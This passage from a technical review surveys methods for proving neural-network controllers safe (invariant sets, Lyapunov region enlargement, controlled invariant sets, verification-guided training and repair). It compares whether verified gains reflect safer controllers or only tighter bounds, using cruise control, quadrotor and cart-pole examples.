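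The strongest correction exactly cancels the growth at x = 1. The vehicle moves from 1.01 to 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.16 and 1.32, then reaches 1.64 at the sixth step. A five-step proof would count 1.01 as a safe start. The one-step test rejects the interval [−1.01, 1.01] because 1.01 moves outside it.

Some safe initial sets pass only after several steps. From [−0.1, 0.4], the reachable sets are [−0.2, 0.05] and then [−0.025, 0.1]. The first is partly outside the initial set, but the second is inside. The general condition for k steps is

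Rₖ ⊆ X₀, with no unsafe states in X₀, R₁, …, Rₖ₋₁.

Every run then returns to X₀ at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, and stays safe in between. This condition would have allowed the 50-step braking proofs to be chained. It also makes the union of X₀ and the exact reachable sets up to step k − 1 an invariant set, which in this example is [−0.2, 0.4].

The computed set may grow too large to fit back into X₀, even if the true set shrinks. Encoding two steps together, as Akinwande and colleagues suggest, can limit this growth. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses a similar K-step certificate, in which every intermediate set must be safe and the last one must lie in a goal set. If that goal set lies inside the initial set, the certificate also proves safety for all time.

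### Finding an invariant set for a trained controller

In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for invariant sets of controllers they may not change. They have in mind a regulator who must decide whether to certify a manufacturer's finished controller.

The verification tool α,β-CROWN can check whether every state in a box is still in that box after one step of the closed loop. But a nonlinear system's invariant sets are rarely boxes. For example, a pendulum leaning to the right may recover if it is swinging back, but fall if it is swinging further out at the same speed. A box centred on the upright position cannot include the first state without also including the second.

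Song and colleagues therefore change the coordinates instead of the shape. They use an invertible neural network, whose structure guarantees that every output comes from exactly one input and that the input can be recovered. It converts a state x into a point z = T(x) with the same number of coordinates. Writing f for one step of the closed loop, the method works as follows:

1. Fix a cube in the new coordinates, with every coordinate between −1 and 1.
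2. Train T so that runs starting in the cube tend to stay there. The controller's weights do not change.
3. Use α,β-CROWN to check that T(f(T⁻¹(z))) lies in the cube for every z in the cube.
4. If the check succeeds, convert the cube back into the original coordinates. The resulting set is invariant.

The last step works because T(x) is in the cube for every state x in the converted set. The check shows that T(f(x)) is then in the cube too, so f(x) is also in the converted set.

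During training, the algorithm follows sampled points for three steps and penalises those that leave a slightly smaller cube. The samples come from the interior and the boundary, from a search for the points that stray farthest, and from difficult points in earlier rounds. A poorly trained T can make the check in step 3 fail, but it can't lead to a false proof.

#### The sets they found

The method found an invariant set for each of the 45 controllers it was tested on, all trained by reinforcement learning. The controllers were for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. The table compares the volumes of the invariant sets with the volume of a box that domain experts had chosen as a preferred size.

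| System | State variables | Neurons | Controllers | Volume found | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 0.929–1.308 | 1.8 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 128 | 20 | 0.033–1.348 | 0.896 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 | 0.008–0.013 | 51.2 |

The 100 per cent success rate is a modest result because a set of any size counts as a success. A system that settles at a stable resting point usually has very small invariant sets around that point, and the training objective does not reward sets with a larger volume. The comparison method found no sets, but its designers meant it to adjust the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch that feature off.

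For the aircraft, the sets fill at most 0.025 per cent of the preferred volume, but in four of the six variables the typical range is more than 60 per cent of the preferred one. A surrounding box with the median ranges as its sides has a volume of about 4.2, and the typical set fills only 0.3 per cent of it. The set must be thin and slanted, so an operator can't judge a starting state by checking each variable separately. The operator can reliably test the state instead by applying T to it and checking that every resulting coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

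Nobody knows how large an invariant set these aircraft controllers could have. The small volumes may therefore reflect the controllers, the method, or both.

#### From invariance to safety

An invariant set proves safety only if it contains no unsafe states. Song and colleagues explain this condition but report no test against a specific set of unsafe states. They estimated the ranges of the variables by sampling, which can miss the extremes. α,β-CROWN could instead be used to bound T⁻¹ over the cube, since T⁻¹ is a network and the cube is a box. This would give guaranteed limits for each variable, though possibly loose ones.

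The proof also relies on a discrete-time model without disturbances, in which the controller receives the exact state. The real system can briefly leave the set between control updates. Covering these moments requires enlarging the set by a bound on how far the system can move in one control period, then checking that the enlarged set is still safe. Song and colleagues assume that standard methods can supply this bound and suggest that it can be neglected in practice if the control period is short enough. Without the bound, however, safety is not proven in continuous time.

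### Enlarging a small proved region

Another approach starts from a region known to be safe and extends it outward. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) apply it to domains of attraction in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*. A safe domain of attraction contains the initial states from which every run, under all permitted disturbances, avoids the unsafe states and converges to a given invariant set, which is a single resting point in their examples.

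The method uses a Lyapunov function ν, which assigns each state an energy-like number that should decrease along every run. The states with ν(x) ≤ c form a region that grows with c. If ν is a suitable quadratic function, these regions are ellipsoids around the resting point.

Serry and colleagues obtain the first region, with level c₁, from a linear approximation near the resting point and a bound on its error. To extend it to a higher level c₂, they verify three conditions for every state with c₁ ≤ ν(x) ≤ c₂ and every permitted disturbance:

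- ν falls by at least a fixed amount ε in the next step.
- The present state is safe.
- The next state is still inside the domain that the analysis covers.

A run that starts in the added layer can't stay there forever, because ν would eventually fall below c₁. It must enter the first region, where the earlier proof applies.

The worked example uses ν(x) = |x|, c₁ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05. For deviations between 0.5 and 1, the next deviation is 2|x| − 1, so ν falls by 1 − |x|. Between 0.4 and 0.5 it falls by at least 0.2. The condition therefore holds up to c₂ = 0.95, and one verification step extends the region from [−0.4, 0.4] to [−0.95, 0.95]. The bound guarantees that every run reaches the first region within 11 steps, though the vehicle needs only four from 0.95.

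#### A second enlargement with a trained function

Ellipsoids fit poorly around irregular unsafe regions. Serry and colleagues therefore train a network ω as a second Lyapunov function with more flexible level sets. They choose two levels, ω₁ < ω₂. All states with ω(x) ≤ ω₁ must lie inside the ellipsoid already proved safe, and one step from any of these states must not raise ω above ω₂. Between the two levels, the same three conditions must hold with ω in place of ν. The region ω(x) ≤ ω₂ is then safe for all time.

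They choose c₂ and ω₂ by searching a grid or random samples for the lowest level at which a condition fails, then setting the value slightly below it. They set ω₁ as low as possible, slightly above the highest level within the proved ellipsoid at which ω does not fall by ε. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN then checks the whole layer, and bisection refines the result.

The tests covered four systems with two or three state variables, including a simplified power system with uncertain damping and two circular unsafe regions. With the full disturbances included, the new function gave the largest certified region in every example. A network trained without disturbances gave no certified region in two of the three examples where one was tried. Verification with full disturbances took 20 to 43 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, but preparing the training data took up to 23 minutes.

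The neural networks in this study are Lyapunov functions, not controllers. The conditions for enlarging the region use only the closed-loop equations, so they could also apply to a neural controller. The first region is harder to obtain because the equations must be smooth near the resting point. A ReLU controller has a kink wherever a neuron's input changes sign, so the method requires that no kink lie at or very near that point.

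#### Differences from the speed search

The search for the highest safe braking speed enlarged the initial set in one variable and recomputed 50 steps each time. A Lyapunov method expands the region from one level set of the Lyapunov function to a larger one, so the region can grow in all variables at once. The method has to verify only the added layer, and only for one step, because the proof for the inner region covers all later steps.

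The speed search stops when a computed reachable set fails the safety test, whereas the Lyapunov enlargement stops when the function no longer decreases, even though the run may be safe. For example, a vehicle may have to move away from its resting point to get around an obstacle, which would increase a function that measures distance from that point. A different function could extend the proof without changing the controller.

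### What any controller could achieve

An initial state outside every region proved safe for one controller might still be safe under a better one. Some controller can keep the state safe for all time if it belongs to a controlled invariant set made up of safe states. From every state in such a set, at least one permitted control input leads to a state in the same set. The union of all these sets is the maximal controlled invariant set, which is the unlimited-time version of the avoidable region that the standard Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives for a finite horizon.

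Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, use small boxes to bound this set from inside and outside. Despite the title, the neural network is part of the plant model, not the controller. It can correct a set of known equations or replace them, and they leave the control input free.

Their outer approximation starts with nothing excluded. In each pass, the algorithm excludes a box if every permitted input takes all the box's states out of the safe set or into boxes already excluded. In the worked example, the first pass excludes deviations above 1.25, because even u = −1 takes them beyond 1.5. The second pass excludes those above 1.125, and the third those above 1.0625. As the boxes get smaller, the limit of these thresholds approaches 1.

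The inner approximation starts with all the safe states. It keeps a box only if a single input takes the whole box into the remaining boxes, and it splits boxes that fail until they reach a minimum width. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining boxes form a controlled invariant set. Stopping earlier would not give a valid inner set, whereas the outer approximation is valid after every pass.

The algorithm has to test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs. It bounds the next state with a box whose edges are linear functions of the input. The test result can change only when an edge of this box crosses an edge of the remaining set. These crossings divide the inputs into pieces, and the algorithm needs to test only one input from each piece.

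If an initial state lies outside the outer approximation, no controller with the same input limits can keep the modelled system safe forever. The full-braking bound plays the same role in the speed search. A state in the inner approximation is safe under some controller, but not necessarily under the one being verified. For example, if training produced a controller whose corrections never exceed 0.6, it could keep the vehicle safe only for initial deviations up to 0.6. A controller that used the full range could keep it safe for deviations up to 1, so failures from deviations between 0.6 and 1 would be avoidable.

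Ye and colleagues model a car 2 metres wide driving at 6 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, so its centre can move 0.75 metres to either side. Computing the inner approximation with boxes down to about 1.5 millimetres wide took 3.8 seconds for steering angles up to 5 degrees and 0.9 seconds for angles up to 10. The plant network imitates a standard vehicle model with a typical error of about 0.7 millimetres, if the published error is in metres. Much finer boxes would therefore add precision beyond the network's accuracy as a model of the vehicle.

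### The price of an unlimited guarantee

A proof of safety for all time usually leaves out some states that are safe forever. In the worked example, all deviations up to 1 are safe. But for an interval [−c, c] with c above 0.6, the state after one step may be only 1 − c from the edge of the interval. A method can therefore prove [−0.99, 0.99] safe only if it overestimates the next state by at most 0.01. A permanent disturbance excludes more states. If a gust can push the vehicle by up to 0.05 at every step, the largest invariant interval shrinks to [−0.95, 0.95], because the proof has to allow for every gust pushing outward.

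Emergency braking doesn't need a separate search for an invariant set if the model keeps a stationary car still, because the stopped states in front of the obstacle already form one. A finite forward proof is then enough, provided it continues until every state in the reachable set is a stopped state. The 50-step braking proofs ended before that point. A cruise controller has no such end point, so a finite proof doesn't establish that it stays safe after the last step.

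## Training and repairing controllers to enlarge the verified region

All the methods described so far take a finished controller and look for initial states from which it is provably safe. An engineer who needs a guarantee for a particular initial set can instead change the controller until the proof for that set succeeds.

The change may remove real failures, or it may only make the network easier to bound. Suppose a network computes u = 2.5·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. This equals −0.5·ReLU(x), the controller of the earlier made-up system, so the true output range is [−0.5, 0]. An interval method that bounds the two terms separately gets [−3, 2.5]. Replacing this network with the simpler one makes the computed range 11 times narrower and could turn an uncertain verdict into a safe one, even though the control inputs stay the same.

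### Training with a growing horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train for the highest reward under the condition that a verifier can prove safety for the first K steps from the whole initial set. A small ReLU network approximates the plant, so α,β-CROWN can bound plant and controller together. They start with a controller from a conventional safe reinforcement-learning method, which penalises failures but proves nothing, and divide the initial set into cells. The horizon k then grows from 1 to K:

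1. Bound the states that each cell can reach after k steps.
2. If some of these bounds touch unsafe states, train the controller further with a penalty on the overlap. Repeat until no bounds touch them or the attempts run out.
3. Store the cells whose bounds come close to the unsafe states, and keep penalising them in later rounds.
4. Move on to k + 1.

Step 3 is there because training for step 30 can undo what the controller learned for step 10.

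For an obstacle between a and b and computed bounds from l to u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

If an obstacle extends from 1 to 2 and the bounds on the vehicle's position are [0.5, 1.2], the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Training can reduce it to zero by shifting the bounds to [0.3, 1], which means the vehicle stops farther away, or by narrowing them to [0.5, 1], which may only mean that the same behavior is bounded more tightly. A falling penalty therefore doesn't show that the controller has become safer.

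Bounding 20 steps at once requires a graph with 20 copies of the controller and plant, all of which must stay in memory during training. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into segments and use the bounds from the end of each segment as the starting set for the next, so memory use depends only on the length of the last segment. For lane following with a horizon of 20 steps, 20 rounds of training on one cell took 25 seconds with this method and 186 seconds without it. At 5 steps there was almost no difference. The bounds passed between segments are boxes, which discard relations between the variables, but training also pushes the controller towards behaviour that keeps these boxes small.

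### Different controllers for different initial states

The penalty doesn't guarantee that every cell passes. After training, Wu and colleagues verify all the cells over the full horizon and record the current controller for those that pass. They group the remaining cells by the constraint that fails, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group. They repeat this until every cell has a verified controller. Before a run, the system looks up the cell that contains its initial state and uses that cell's controller throughout.

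The verified region is the union of the regions proved safe for different controllers. A single controller covered 97.6 per cent of the initial set for a two-dimensional quadrotor with fixed obstacles, 96.9 per cent with moving obstacles, and 74.7 per cent for a three-dimensional quadrotor. Additional controllers brought all three to 100 per cent. Looking up the controller for an initial state requires measuring that state accurately, because an error near a cell boundary could select a controller that has not been proved safe from the true state.

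The table compares the results with those of five safe reinforcement-learning methods that don't use a verifier in training. The baseline horizon is the longest over which any of these methods was provably safe from the whole initial set.

| System | State variables | Verified steps | Best baseline, steps | Reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
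| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

These horizons are short in real time. The quadrotors advance in steps of 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover 1 second in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. Even 0.3 seconds is long enough to test the controller, because a quadrotor with its motors off would fall 0.44 metres, and the obstacle representing the ground is only 0.05 metres below the lowest starting position. Simulations from 10 million sampled initial states showed no failure in any of the five systems over 500 steps, well beyond the proved horizons. The proofs apply to the network that stands in for the plant, which has only two layers of 6 neurons for the two-dimensional quadrotor.

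Lane following lost by far the most reward, ending 44 per cent below the best baseline. That baseline already had 80-step proofs for 99.8 per cent of the initial set, and at least 99.9 per cent was safe in simulation, so nearly half the reward was given up to cover the last 0.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues used a single controller here, but with their own lookup they might lose less reward by keeping the high-reward controller wherever it has a proof and using a more cautious one elsewhere.

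*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reuses the growing horizon for controllers that work from images. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) enlarges the operating region instead. If training finds no verified policy for the larger region, the algorithm restores the last verified policy, stops expanding in that direction and tries the next direction. This resembles the search for the highest safe braking speed, except that the policy is retrained between runs and the guarantee is statistical.

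### Training on relaxed bounds

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train a randomly initialised controller without a reward, using only computed reachable sets. "Relaxed" refers to CROWN's linear bounds, which are looser than exact verification but still sound.

After each update, the algorithm recomputes the sets up to the horizon. The loss rewards small sets close to the goal and penalises overlap with obstacles. (The published weights for the first experiment have reversed signs for overlap with the goal and with the obstacles, so they should be checked against the code before reuse.) These loss terms are soft penalties and don't guarantee safety by themselves. The proof comes from computing the same kind of bounds for the trained controller and checking that they avoid the obstacles.

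A neural controller steering a unicycle past two obstacles passed this check over 24 steps. A simpler controller, a linear function of the state plus a constant, also avoided the obstacles in the sampled runs, but its computed sets touched one of them. In another experiment, an extra term in the loss penalised changes in the bounds from one step to the next. The set computed for step 23 then lay inside the set for step 22, so the step 22 set was invariant.

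Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers with different weights, 4 and 0.05, on the volume of the computed sets. The vehicles behaved almost identically and their sampled reachable sets were nearly the same, but the larger weight produced much tighter bounds, which made that controller easier to verify but no safer. Tighter bounds are still useful if a fast verifier has to check new requirements while the vehicle is moving.

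### Repair after a failed proof

Retraining can change a controller everywhere, including where it already worked. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO to change it only where a failed reachability computation shows a need. The action that needs changing may come several steps before the violation, as their cruise-control model illustrates. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared relative to the car ahead. (This is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond any ordinary car.)

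Suppose the gap is 3 metres, the cars are closing at 20 metres per second, and the controller doesn't brake. One step later the gap is 1 metre. The cars haven't collided, but full braking would take 2 metres to stop the approach, so changing the next action can't prevent a collision. Full braking one step earlier would have left a gap of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the car would then have needed only 0.5 metres to stop the approach.

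ReachECO finds this earlier action as follows:

1. Compute reachable boxes forward until an action leads from one of them into the unsafe states or into states from which failure is known to be inevitable.
2. Look for a different action from that box that avoids both.
3. If there is none, go back to the preceding box and look for an action that allows one more safe step. Continue backward as far as necessary.
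4. Once every failing box has a safe continuation, choose the new actions and repeat the forward computation from the earliest affected step.

The constraint in step 3 covers every possible outcome. For a three-step continuation, there must be a safe action now, a safe action from every box that can result, and a safe action from every box that can result from those. The algorithm stores all the safe choices it finds, because two constraints may require different actions from the same part of the state space. A constraint solver then looks for a combination that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original controller. If every allowed action from a box makes failure inevitable, the algorithm adds the box to the losing set so that it can detect subsequent failures sooner.

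The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and return one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which are built from small lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons but can still be trained by gradient descent. A patch corrects the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. An ordinary ReLU network like the 2019 braking controller has no such cells, so its designers would first have to train a different kind of controller.

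ReachECO returns a repaired controller only after the forward computation has proved it safe for the chosen horizon or for all time. Otherwise it returns "unknown". If the search is exhaustive and the constraint solver doesn't time out, ReachECO finds a repair whenever one exists within the given cells, actions and over-approximations.

### What the repairs cost

ReachECO obtained proofs for all nine controllers in the experiments:

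| Task | Controllers | Time | Cells changed | Mean reward before | Mean reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 19 seconds on average | 153 on average | 2,434 | 3,861 |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| Car with two obstacles | 1 | 42 seconds | 39 | not reported | not reported |

The cruise-control times are for runs that started with only the collision states as known failures and tried only full braking as an alternative. With the exact losing set, repair took about 2 seconds. On a smaller initial set, letting the search add states to the losing set cut its time from 163 seconds to 29.

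Before repair, between 12 and 33 per cent of sampled cruise-control runs ended in a collision, depending on the controller; afterwards, none did. The rise in reward comes mainly from removing these collisions, each of which carries a 2,000-point penalty. If rewards vary little among colliding runs and among collision-free runs, the published means and standard deviations imply that collision-free runs earned about 3,874 points before repair. The mean for all runs after repair was 3,861, so the patches barely reduced the reward for ordinary driving.

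Supervised fine-tuning of the same controllers also led to a proof, but it changed the output in 97 per cent of states, whereas ReachECO changed it in 8 per cent with the same information about the losing set. Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned a ReLU controller in five runs with a reward based on the smallest gap so far, but none of the runs eliminated collisions in simulation.

The docking proofs start from a larger initial set than the one that no tool in the annual competition has verified, and they continue until the craft docks. One of the three controllers passed without any repair, so its proof is due to the type of controller and the verifier. The competition's own controller has still not been proved safe.

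### Fine-tuning from traced-back failures

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) combines the information from a failed proof with ordinary retraining. Its controllers are decision trees, which also divide the state space into regions with one action each. When a reachable set violates the requirement, the algorithm traces it back through the recorded actions to the regions that led to it. Half of the new training episodes start in those regions, and the verifier then tests the retrained tree. The algorithm rejects the new tree if the verifier proves less about it than about the current one.

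To measure how much the traced-back starts contribute, König and colleagues also ran the loop with ordinary starting states. They used two standard problems. In mountain car, the controller has to swing a car with a weak engine out of a valley within 200 steps. In cart-pole, it has to move a cart so that a pole stays upright and the cart stays within its track.

| Average result | Before | With traced-back starts | With ordinary starts |
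|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: starts with a proof | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Cart-pole: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: reward | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The traced-back starts led to complete mountain-car proofs in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for ordinary starts. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training and keeping only the trees that verified at least as well. No cart-pole controller had a proof for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

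The longer cart-pole proofs came with a 15 per cent loss of reward. König and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning episodes ended after 200 steps, while reward was measured over 500. If so, longer episodes might recover some of the loss.

High reward was also a poor guide to safety. One cart-pole controller had a near-perfect score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled initial conditions. A test with 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

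### Safer, or only easier to bound

Counting simulated failures before and after a repair can separate the two effects, and by this measure the cruise-control repairs greatly improved safety. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison. For each system, the table uses the baseline with the highest verified share at the horizon their method reached, and divides the initial set according to the results. The last column is 100 per cent minus the other two.

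| System | Proved safe | Failed in simulation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 82.6% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 60.4% | 0.1% | 39.5% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 57.1% | 0.8% | 42.1% |
| 3D quadrotor | 41.1% | 24.6% | 34.3% |

Wu and colleagues' method proved the whole initial set safe in each case. For the two-dimensional quadrotors, the verified share was about 40 percentage points higher than for the comparison controllers, but simulation had found failures in less than 1 per cent of the set, so nearly all of that gain probably came from tighter bounds. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the gain was 59 points, of which at least 25 correspond to real failures that the new controllers avoid. These figures compare different controllers, and Wu and colleagues don't report the same figures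 for their own controller before the verification-guided training.

Sampling can also directly measure how loose the bounds are. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, add the width of the reachable sets to the training loss, which slightly reduces performance. They then simulate 64 starts from each of 1,000 initial sets and compare the smallest box around the simulated states with the computed set. Their training brought the two volumes much closer together. If the computed set shrinks while the sampled box stays the same, only the bounds have improved. When the box shrinks too, the controller is also keeping its runs closer together, although they can still hit an obstacle.

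König and colleagues tested the mountain-car starting regions that had no proof and found a real failure to reach the goal in 98.6 per cent of them. Looseness in the verification therefore explains very little of the gap in the verified share, and the rise in that share from 55.7 to 99.6 per cent comes almost entirely from better controllers.

For the car with two obstacles, it is unclear whether ReachECO's repair removed rare collisions or only compensated for loose bounds. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. The simulations show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of starts fail, and they almost never passed through some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed. More simulations from the parts of the initial set that led to the failed proof could reveal a real collision.
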